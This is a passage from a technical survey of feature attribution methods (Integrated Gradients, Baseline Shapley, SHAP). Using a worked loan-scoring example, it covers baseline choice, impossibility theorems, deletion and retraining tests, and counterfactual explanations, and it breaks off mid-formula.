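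Sundararajan and Najmi used theorems about dividing the cost of a joint project to conclude that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies Shapley's axioms together with affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality leaves only Integrated Gradients. Both results also need minor technical conditions. The cost theorems assume a zero baseline and an output that never falls as a feature rises, so for both results Sundararajan and Najmi had to convert general models into that form. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn objected in 2022 that machine-learning models differ too much from cost functions for the proof about Integrated Gradients to carry over as it stood.

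The first uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients also had gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They had also argued that, among path methods, only the straight path preserves symmetry. Later researchers found counterexamples to both claims. Against the second, a method can use a straight path whenever two features have matching values, as the symmetry axiom requires, and a bent path otherwise.

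Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four characterizations of Integrated Gradients, each with its own assumptions.

| Methods considered | Conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single path on which no feature reverses direction | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, proportionality and non-decreasing positivity |
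| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline | Division of products of powers by exponent, and continuity |

In the first characterization, affine scale invariance forces the path to keep the same shape for every input, which rules out the bending paths. Non-decreasing positivity means that if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no attribution is negative. Symmetric monotonicity means that if one feature has a steeper slope than another everywhere, its attribution per unit of change must be at least as large, even if the two features are in different models. Continuity means that as polynomials approximate a model more and more closely, their attributions approach the model's.

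These theorems cover smooth models and, with some adjustments, networks with ReLUs, but only where the integral exists. It does not exist for the function that returns the larger of two numbers when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), because the function has a kink all along the straight line between them. Decision trees also lack the gradients the method needs, because their output changes in jumps. Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo recommend Baseline Shapley partly for that reason.

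A uniqueness theorem therefore supports a method only to the extent that the theorem's conditions suit the task. Proportionality makes sense when the features are sums of money paid into a common fund, but less so for the loan model, because adding income bands to years of credit record would be meaningless. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that there is one best method.

### One name, several Shapley values

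Sundararajan and Najmi object that a model's prediction does not have a single set of Shapley values. Shapley's theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function v, and there are several ways to derive v from a model. Each gives attributions that satisfy Shapley's axioms for its own v, so providers could truthfully claim to use the unique Shapley value and still report different attributions.

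One example is a model that multiplies two yes-or-no features, with data in which half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), Baseline Shapley with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. Averaging over baselines from the data gives each feature 1/4. Drawing the two features' baseline values separately, so that (0, 1) and (1, 0) also occur, gives each feature 3/8. The totals for the two features therefore also differ, at 1, 1/2 and 3/4 respectively.

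Another version of SHAP uses conditional expectations. To compute v(S), it averages the model's output over the records that match the input on every feature in S. This agrees with averaging over baselines when the features are independent, but it can break the dummy axiom when they are correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare record both are 5. The model's output for that record is 25, about 22.5 above the average. The conditional version gives x and y 11.25 each, because knowing that x is 5 identifies the record. Baseline Shapley, averaged over baselines from the data, gives all 22.5 to y.

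In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, the conditional version also gave attributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical, because no two patients then shared any exact value. A conditional attribution to sex or ethnicity therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that the model uses that feature.

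### Computing the attributions

Exact Baseline Shapley needs the model's output for every combination of baseline and actual values, which is up to 2ⁿ evaluations for n features. That is 8 for the loan model, just over a million for 20 features and over a billion for 30. Specialized methods can avoid running this many evaluations. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass through a network.

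For other models, software usually samples, either by drawing random orders of switching or by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of combinations, as KernelSHAP does. Both methods need only query access if the outputs include scores. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, which an auditor with only query access would have to estimate by making small changes to each feature.

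Computers usually approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients by averaging the gradient at a number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the attributions and f(x) − f(x′). With their formula, which uses equally spaced points ending at the input itself, the loan model gives:

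| Points | Income | Credit record | Sum | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 36 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 13.86 | 20.79 | 2.79 |
| 50 | 6.18 | 12.36 | 18.54 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 6.03 | 12.06 | 18.09 | 0.09 |

With a single point, the calculation gives the gradient multiplied by the input. A large gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output from the baseline means that the calculation needs more points. A small gap does not prove that each attribution is right, because errors in different features can cancel out.

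The gap doesn't measure the error in sampled Shapley values. In any order of switching, the changes in output add up to the total, so the gap is zero even with one random order. For the loan model, a single order would give income either 0 or 18 instead of 9. With 100 random orders, income's attribution would typically be off by about 0.9, and the gap would still be zero. KernelSHAP's regression also forces its attributions to add up to the total. An auditor can instead repeat the provider's calculation with the same random seed to check the arithmetic, then use new seeds to see how much the attributions vary.

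## Choosing the baseline

A provider can change an explanation by choosing a different baseline, even if it calculates every attribution exactly. The table gives the Integrated Gradients attributions for the declined applicant, (2, 3, 0), from the all-zero baseline and three others.

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Income | Credit record | Group membership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
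| (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 6 | 12 | −4 | 14 |

If the baseline is (0, 3, 0), only income changes and gets all 18 points; if it is (2, 0, 0), the same is true of the credit record. Starting from (0, 0, 1), which scores 4, the applicant gains 18 points through income and credit record and loses 4 by not belonging to the protected group.

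The inventors of Integrated Gradients recommended a baseline with a score near zero, but three of these four baselines score exactly zero and each gives a different answer. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a single feature. The function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and nothing about the function makes one of them a better baseline than the others.

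The provider also has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing. The loan model can't run without an income, so the calculation must substitute a value when income is treated as missing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines the assumptions about missing features behind different baselines. Zero years of clean credit record, for instance, could describe someone who has never borrowed or someone who defaulted last month, and both differ from an applicant whose record is unknown.

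### Features that always get zero

If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input (xᵢ = x′ᵢ), both Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give it an attribution of exactly zero, however the model uses it. This can be proved in one step for each method.

- Integrated Gradients multiplies the feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. That difference is 0, so the attribution is 0 however steep the slope.
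- Baseline Shapley takes a weighted sum of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Adding i to S means replacing its baseline value with its actual value. These are equal, so both terms are the model's output for the same input, and every difference is 0.

Sarpong and Commey list this property as an axiom called missingness, and it is one of the conditions from which Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP. It fits Lipton's difference condition, but it gives group membership an attribution of zero against the all-zero baseline, even though changing g to 1 would reverse the decision.

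An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for each sensitive feature, setting its baseline to each of its other possible values and leaving the rest of the baseline unchanged. In the loan model, changing the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) changes the attribution of group membership from 0 to −4. If the calculation is exact, any nonzero attribution proves that the output depends on the feature.

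The auditor can also use the applicant's own data as the baseline, with only the sensitive feature changed. With (2, 3, 1) as the baseline, completeness implies that the whole difference of −4 is attributed to group membership. The auditor can calculate this by comparing two outputs, which requires only query access.

A zero from a varied baseline is weaker evidence. Suppose the lender's model gave the extra 4 points only to applicants in income band 3 or above. This applicant is in band 2, so group membership would get zero with either baseline, (0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), because neither calculation uses an income high enough to trigger the rule. To detect the rule, the auditor would have to vary income too.

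Using many baselines can shrink the attribution instead of removing it. If 5% of the past applicants in a background dataset belong to the protected group, the declined applicant's average attribution for group membership is 5% of −4, or −0.2, which a provider that rounds to whole points would report as 0.

### The main options

Zeros are a reasonable baseline when zero means "none", as with a count of late payments. In a photograph, though, zero usually means black, which is a colour. If a provider uses a black image to explain why a classifier labelled a photograph a crow, the bird's black pixels get zero attribution even if the classifier relies on them. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred copy of the photograph or an average image. But blurring barely changes a clear sky, so the sky gets almost no attribution either.

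If the baseline is the average input, the attributions explain how a case differs from the average. But the average may not resemble any real case. For example, the average of a large set of photographs is roughly a uniform grey, and the average of a yes-or-no feature may be 0.1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the mean state may be a poor baseline if it never occurs, which is common when there are many features.

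The score of the average input can also differ from the average score. Suppose a lender has had two applicants. One had a = 1 and b = 4 and scored 16, and the other had a = 4 and b = 1 and scored 4. Their average score is 10, but an applicant with their average features would score about 15.6. The declined applicant's score is 8 points above the average score but only about 2.4 above the score of an applicant with average features.

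Using a distribution of training examples as the baseline avoids inventing an average person, and the attributions explain how the output differs from the typical output. But averaging over many comparisons can hide large effects in individual ones. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. The hour of day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out, yet it had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

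The calculation can also run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, even if the baseline is a real person. For example, Baseline Shapley might combine a 20-year-old applicant's age with the baseline person's 30 years of credit history. The model's outputs for such combinations may be arbitrary because training does little to constrain them.

In another of Merrick and Taly's cases, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They explained one person's low prediction using baseline values drawn evenly from each feature's range. Capital gains got an attribution of −0.79, by far the largest. The person had no capital gains, which was true of over 90% of the people in the dataset, but nearly all the artificial baselines had some. With real people as baselines, the attribution was −0.03.

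A matched comparison group narrows the question. If grading software gives an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, one grade higher, rather than with all the essays. But the provider's choice of what to match on can hide a feature's influence. If a lender compares each applicant only with people of the same sex, sex gets an attribution of exactly zero for everyone, even if the model uses it directly.

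### Accepted applicants as baselines

An explanation of why a loan applicant was refused should use approved applicants as baselines. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicted loan defaults. The model gave one high-income borrower a risk score of 0.28, which was too high for approval.

| Baselines | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
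|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The borrower's debt-to-income ratio, credit score and income seemed not to matter when the baseline was all applicants, but all three counted against the borrower when it was accepted applicants. The two largest attributions were the same with either baseline, so a lender that gave only two reasons would have given the same ones.

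The lender still has to choose which accepted applicants to use as the baseline. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a common practice of setting every feature at or near its best value, and suggests that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. Almost anyone falls short of a perfect applicant on almost every feature, including features that would not have prevented approval.

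An accepted applicant just above the threshold is a baseline closer to the decision, but there may be many such applicants. In the loan model, an applicant with income band 5 and two years of clean credit record scores exactly 20 and passes. From that baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the declined applicant −19 for income and +17 for credit record, which add up to the 2-point shortfall. If the baseline is instead the approved applicant (2, 3, 1), who scores 22, the only reason given for the decline is group membership.

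*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real applicants whose scores fall within a passing band as baselines, and acknowledges that neither of its two ways of selecting them follows from the Shapley rule. Recalibrating the model can change who falls within the band. The method divides the features into six blocks, so each baseline needs only 64 runs of the model. But if a block such as revolving credit, which includes credit cards, receives an attribution, the lender can't tell from it whether to cite high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

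### Reference groups for images

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, apply the idea of a comparison group to images. An image classifier's last layers contain many channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern and records where in the image it occurs. DiffCAM gives each channel a weight according to how well it helps to separate the image from a reference group:

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

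Here z lists the image's average activation in each channel, μ is the group's mean, and S measures how much the group's members vary. A channel therefore gets a large weight if the image is far from the group's mean in a pattern of activation that varies little within the group. Adding up the weighted channels gives a heat map.

The comparison group determines which question an explanation answers. For a handwritten 9, comparing it with all the other digits highlights what makes it a 9, while comparing it with only zeros highlights what distinguishes it from a 0. Li and colleagues also compared misclassified zeros with ordinary zeros, and the heat maps highlighted broken loops and stray curves.

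DiffCAM doesn't use the model's output. This lets it work on networks with no classifier attached, but its weights don't attribute a difference in output and don't satisfy completeness. They describe how the network represents the image differently from the group, which may not be what decided the label. DiffCAM also assumes that the classifier decides from a weighted sum of the final channels. To test faithfulness, Li and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 images and measured how far the predicted probability fell. DiffCAM was competitive with earlier heat-map methods on this test.

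### How far attributions move

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 photographs. A method scores higher if the model's output rises quickly as the highest-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The scores of the paper's own variant, which follows a different path from baseline to input, varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345. These scores measure the quality of the pixel ranking on one test, not how much individual attributions changed.

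Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, examined how feature rankings varied when the background records changed. They kept the model and the input the same and drew five samples of 100 background records. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two small datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. The researchers did not fully control the sampling of feature combinations, so the choice of records may not explain all the variation.

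Some providers compress the background data into a few cluster averages. This makes repeated runs agree more closely, but Hwang and colleagues also found that the resulting explanation can differ from the one the full background data gives. Using a decision tree on the same credit dataset, they compared the top three features from compressed data and from random samples with the top three from the full data. The disagreement exceeded a reference level based on randomly perturbed rankings in 89% of comparisons for compressed data and 6% for random samples.

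*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) found that KernelSHAP was the most sensitive of six methods to changes in the background data, though it tested only one case from each of four time-series datasets. *RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. These findings are compatible, because two large samples from the same population have similar averages, but 100 records may be too few to reliably rank features with similar attributions.

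Averaging over several baselines is a common remedy, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes several versions of it. Averaging reduces the influence of any one baseline, but the provider still has to choose the set. In the loan model, averaging the attributions from the baselines (0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0) gives 9 for income and 9 for credit record, a result that neither baseline gives alone.

### When the dependence is legitimate

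Sarpong and Commey reply that attributions ought to change with the baseline, because different baselines answer different questions. They see a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline, or when they present their attributions as the only correct ones. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise describes an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes the question clear. Merrick and Taly would have the person asking the question choose the comparison before anyone calculates attributions. The provider would then report how the attributions vary across the chosen baselines, not just their average.

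This is a good defence of the methods, but a provider can disclose its baseline and still not answer the question a person has. For example, explaining why someone scored 18 rather than 0 is of little use if they needed 20. A provider could also try several baselines and publish the most flattering result. To prevent this, it could fix the baseline before making any decisions and record its reasons. An auditor could then check the arithmetic and, separately, judge whether the comparison suits the question.

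### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone reporting attributions state ten items. The right-hand column shows these items for Integrated Gradients on the loan model, with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline.

| What to report | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, training and the output explained | The loan formula; the score, not the decision |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | Three features; signed attributions |
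| 3. Baseline or distribution of baselines | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4. How the method represents missing features | By their baseline values |
| 5. Path or sampling method | Straight line, 300 points |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Satisfies completeness; fails demand monotonicity |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Completeness gap of 0.09; no random seed |
| 8. Whether attributions change when the model's parameters or training labels are randomised | Replacing 4g with 4a changes income's attribution from 6 to 14 |
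| 9. A test of faithfulness and a test of stability | Setting the credit record to 0 lowers the score by 18, not 12; one more income band raises income's attribution from 6 to 9 |
| 10. Known ways the method can fail here | Group membership gets zero because g is 0 in both cases |

The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and under it providers would have to state the baseline but not justify it. One of the survey's own examples explains a borrower's predicted risk of default using 1,000 training records as baselines. This satisfies the third item, but it only explains why the borrower's risk differs from the average. If the lender declined the loan, the borrower would still not know how they differed from approved applicants.

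## What attribution scores do and do not reveal about a model

Even if a lender completes every item on this checklist and calculates the attribution for income perfectly, the applicant can't tell from that attribution whether a higher income would raise the score.

### Identical attributions, opposite behaviour

If a model has a single feature z, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any method that satisfies completeness must give z an attribution of f(1) − f(0), because the attributions must sum to that difference and z is the only feature. The table compares three such models. The second model's output rises as 4z until z reaches 0.5, then falls as 3 − 2z.

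| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4z, then 3 − 2z | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| z(1 − z) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |

z has the same attribution in the first two models, but raising z from 1 increases the output of one and lowers that of the other. In the third, z has an attribution of zero, yet moving it even slightly in either direction changes the output.

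The same thing can happen with several features. Suppose the lender adds a term to the loan model, so that the score is a × b² + 4g + 4a(2 − a). The new term is 0 at the all-zero baseline and 0 for the declined applicant, whose income band, a, is 2. The applicant still scores 18, and the attributions are still 6 and 12 under Integrated Gradients and 9 and 9 under Baseline Shapley. But one more income band, which would have raised the score to 27 and secured the loan under the original model, would lower it to 15 under the new one.

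### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The paper treats the use of attributions as a hypothesis test of a claim about the model's behaviour near an input, such as "raising this feature slightly would raise the output". A test is any rule, possibly randomised, that takes the attributions and returns yes or no.

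They judge a test by two numbers. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the claim is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the claim is false. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models in some class. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on the attributions can guarantee more:

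sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

One assumption is that the feature can vary around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The other is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which are made of joined straight segments, like the second model in the table. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

The proof needs only models that add up a separate function fⱼ of each feature. For these, the attribution of feature j is

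Aⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This fixes the height of the curve at the input relative to its average height over the baseline, but not its slope at the input. We can therefore draw any curve near the input and adjust it further away until the average gives the desired attribution. Two models can then have identical attributions even though the claim is true for one and false for the other. Any test based on these attributions must return "yes" with the same probability p for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

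The condition on the baseline matters because bending the curve far from the input changes the attribution only if part of the baseline lies in the region where the curve was bent. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the first two models in the table would give z attributions of 0.1 and −0.2, so the attributions would distinguish them. But because of completeness, anyone who requests attributions from many baselines close to the applicant is in effect requesting the model's output at each one, and could submit those baselines as inputs instead.

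### Recourse, spurious features and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on two practical tasks. The recourse task was to tell whether changing a feature in a given direction would improve the output. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output was sensitive to a feature that ought not to matter. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The paper reports the results only as ROC curves, which show how the rate of correct alarms rises with the rate of false alarms as a test becomes less strict. It gives no summary score for each method, so readers have to judge from the graphs how far each one was from chance.

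Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly on the model. For recourse, an auditor submits the changed input. The auditor can answer the applicant's question about one more income band with a single query, which returns 27 for the original loan model and 15 for the altered one. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere in a range, the auditor can submit many inputs from that range and see how much the output varies.

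The number of queries depends on how finely the auditor covers the range. Testing ten values of one feature takes ten queries, but testing every combination of ten values for three features takes 1,000, about as many as computing exact Baseline Shapley attributions for ten features from one baseline. No finite number of queries can rule out a narrow spike between the tested inputs, so any guarantee also needs a limit on how fast the output can change.

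### What the theorem leaves open

A worst-case result does not show that attributions are usually misleading. The class of possible models includes functions that no lender would train, and a real model may well behave much the same near the applicant as it does further away.

The theorem does not apply to every model. If the lender's model is linear, each feature's attribution divided by its distance from the baseline is the feature's slope, which is the same everywhere. A score of 5a + 2b would give the declined applicant's income an attribution of 10 over two bands, so each further band would add another 5 points. The plain gradient also gives an exact answer to questions about infinitesimally small changes, and the theorem does not cover it because it is not complete. Complete methods still fail on such questions, since the first two models in the table have the same attribution but slopes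 of 1 and −2 at the input.

Another reply is that the theorem tests attributions for something they were never meant to measure. Sundararajan and Najmi present attribution as a form of cost sharing, which divides the output among features as partners would divide the cost of a joint project. A partner's share of the bill need not equal what the project would save if that partner used it a little less. *InstaSHAP* (2025) makes the same distinction geometrically, arguing that SHAP measures the height of a function rather than its slope, so tests that treat it like a gradient are "ill-posed".

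*InstaSHAP* gives the example of the model cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4 the cosine is zero, so the attribution of x₁ is also zero, even though the model depends on x₁. The paper recommends computing the attribution at many inputs and checking whether it varies. For models that add up separate functions of each feature, plotting a feature's attribution against its value reproduces that feature's function, apart from an added constant. Such a plot would show that the output of the second model in the table falls when the feature's value exceeds 0.5.

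For models with interactions, the plot is harder to read. In the loan model, Baseline Shapley from the all-zero baseline gives an applicant outside the protected group an income attribution of ab²/2. At income band 2 that is 1 point with one year of clean credit record and 9 points with three years, so a plot against income alone shows scattered points instead of a curve. The defence also leaves much of the criticism unanswered, because a lender that sends an applicant one set of attributions has not sent a plot. The applicant will probably read "income: 6 points" as advice about income.

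Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that the problem is that the question is vague. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers. A statistic is useful in practice only if people know which question it answers, and even well-understood ones such as p-values are often misread. Attribution methods are supposed to show which features are important, but they disagree, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

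*Towards trustable SHAP scores* argues that even exactly computed SHAP values can mislead about which features influence a decision more. It proposes replacing the usual value function with one based on abductive explanations, which are sets of features whose values are enough to guarantee the decision. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead drops completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions up from very simple functions. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that gives up completeness, but the method's inventors still have to show that it can be used to answer the question someone has.

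Attributions can also mislead people who take them as facts about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records the temperature plus some electrical noise, and another records only the noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the temperature exactly. These methods give the second reading a nonzero attribution even though it is unrelated to the temperature. This is a serious fault for a scientist looking for the causes of a disease, but it is the right answer for an auditor, because the model does use that reading.

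A practitioner's essay, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, objects to what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on these methods until someone has defined perfectly what they measure. The objection is reasonable for developers looking for bugs. If a surprising attribution leads them to suspect a feature, they can test the model directly, and a false lead wastes little of their time. An applicant who receives the attributions as a final answer usually can't test the model.

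### How much an explanation rules out

Another way to judge an explanation is by how far it narrows down the possible models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of models. The first contains every model that someone considers possible and that gives the observed output for an input. The second contains only the models from the first set that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, measured by how well the models in each set can fit randomly assigned labels.

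This sets a higher standard than faithfulness. An explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but eliminates nothing. An explanation can also eliminate some models without being informative. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so a gradient of zero excludes only the trees that have a boundary exactly at the input. The remaining trees can still give almost any output elsewhere.

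SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over a much wider area than a gradient does, but this doesn't always help. For ten features it reports ten numbers, which depend on 1,023 unknown averages of the model's output. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite number of people who share none in tiny regions of their own and score them arbitrarily, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The result holds even for models that sum a separate deep tree for each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

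SHAP becomes informative when the depth of the tree has a known limit, and gradients become informative when there are known limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes. A provider could therefore disclose such a limit with the explanation. It could also state that the explanation changes only slowly within a certain distance of the applicant, which makes gradients informative for any differentiable model whose steepness is limited. An auditor with only query access could refute such a statement with a single counterexample but could not confirm it by sampling.

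Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act without such additions. No court has ruled on the question. Their proofs also depend on the full range of models a class could contain, so they show little about the models that training typically produces. An auditor who has good reason to think a lender's model is smooth can learn more from an attribution than one who knows nothing about the model.

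### Correlated features and retrained models

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what people can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A computer has checked the proof. Suppose a lender has two nearly identical measures of income. One accurate model may rely mostly on the first measure, and another, trained on the same data, mostly on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares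 a tie. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models, which makes the results more stable but leaves correlated features tied. The average may suit a researcher studying what predicts default, but it could misdescribe the particular model that declined an applicant.

*Signal or noise?* measured this kind of instability in neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds were all accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for the simple task of recognizing a normal heart rhythm. The study treats this as a problem for implementation invariance, but similar accuracy is a much weaker condition than identical outputs, so the maps may have differed because the networks worked differently. The study also points out that highlighting part of a heartbeat, such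 as the T-wave, doesn't reveal whether its height, shape or timing mattered.

### Deletion and retraining tests

Researchers often defend an attribution method with a deletion test, in which they replace the features with the highest attributions and measure how far the output falls. This tests only what happens when those features take their replacement values. In the one-feature model whose output rises and then falls, replacing z = 1 with 0 lowers the output by exactly 1, as the attribution predicts. But someone who raises z from 1 to increase the output will lower it instead.

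Deletion tests also can't always distinguish between attribution methods. In the loan model, setting either income or credit record to zero lowers the declined applicant's score by 18. The two features therefore come out as equally important, and the test can't show whether the 18 points should be split 6 and 12 or 9 and 9.

Deletion also creates unusual inputs. A photograph covered in grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier may fail because of the patches and not because it has lost the relevant pixels. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) deals with this by training a new model on the altered data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies it to tables of data as follows:

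1. Compute attributions for every training example and average them into one ranking of the features.
2. Replace the top 5% of features with their training averages, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy on the test data.
4. Repeat with the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%.

A ranking scores better when accuracy falls faster as features are removed. Because the ranking is an average over the whole dataset, a good score doesn't validate the explanation of any one decision. One of the datasets covers 30,000 credit card clients, about 22% of whom defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default is right about 78% of the time. The original model's accuracy was 77.4%, which left little room for it to fall, whichever features were removed.

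On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports that accuracy fell to about 30% after its method removed half the pixels, lower than for any rival method. This is good evidence that the removed pixels held information a network needs to classify the photographs, but weaker evidence about what the original network used, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network trained after the pixels are removed. Suppose a lender's model relies on declared income and ignores an almost identical figure from payslips. An accurate attribution will rank declared income first, but a model retrained without it can use the payslip figure and do just as well, so ROAR would give the accurate attribution a poor score.

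Retraining also lets information leak through the deletions. If the deleted pixels are exactly those that make up a bird, the retrained network can recognize the bird from the shape of the hole. RemOve And Debias (ROAD) avoids retraining and fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that ROAR and most tests without retraining can rank methods inconsistently. A method may score well when researchers delete the most important features first and badly when they delete the least important first.

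The result of a removal test also depends on which values replace the removed features. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that the test is biased if these values differ from the attribution's baseline, because the attributions describe the difference from that baseline. It also tested a version of ROAR that removes relevant features whether their attributions are positive or negative. With 90% of the features removed, accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal, and also lower than after ordinary ROAR.

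Random removal is also a useful control for a single decision. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) compares each targeted deletion with deleting the same number of items at random. An auditor with query access can test a lender's explanation the same way. The auditor replaces the features named in the explanation with their baseline values, then does the same with an equal number of other features chosen at random. If the score changes as much both times, the lender has no grounds for singling out the features it named.

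## Finding an input change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes an input close to the original for which the model would have returned the foil (the alternative outcome being asked about). An example is "if you had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000, the bank would have offered you the loan". An applicant who already has a higher income in mind can test it with a single query, but a counterfactual explanation comes from searching for a change that would alter the decision. For a language model, the changed input would be an edited prompt.

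An auditor can use one query to check whether the explanation is valid, meaning that the change alters the decision. Checking that the change is minimal is harder, because the auditor must know how the provider measures the size of a change and then rule out every smaller one.

### Minimising the distance to the target

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

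arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

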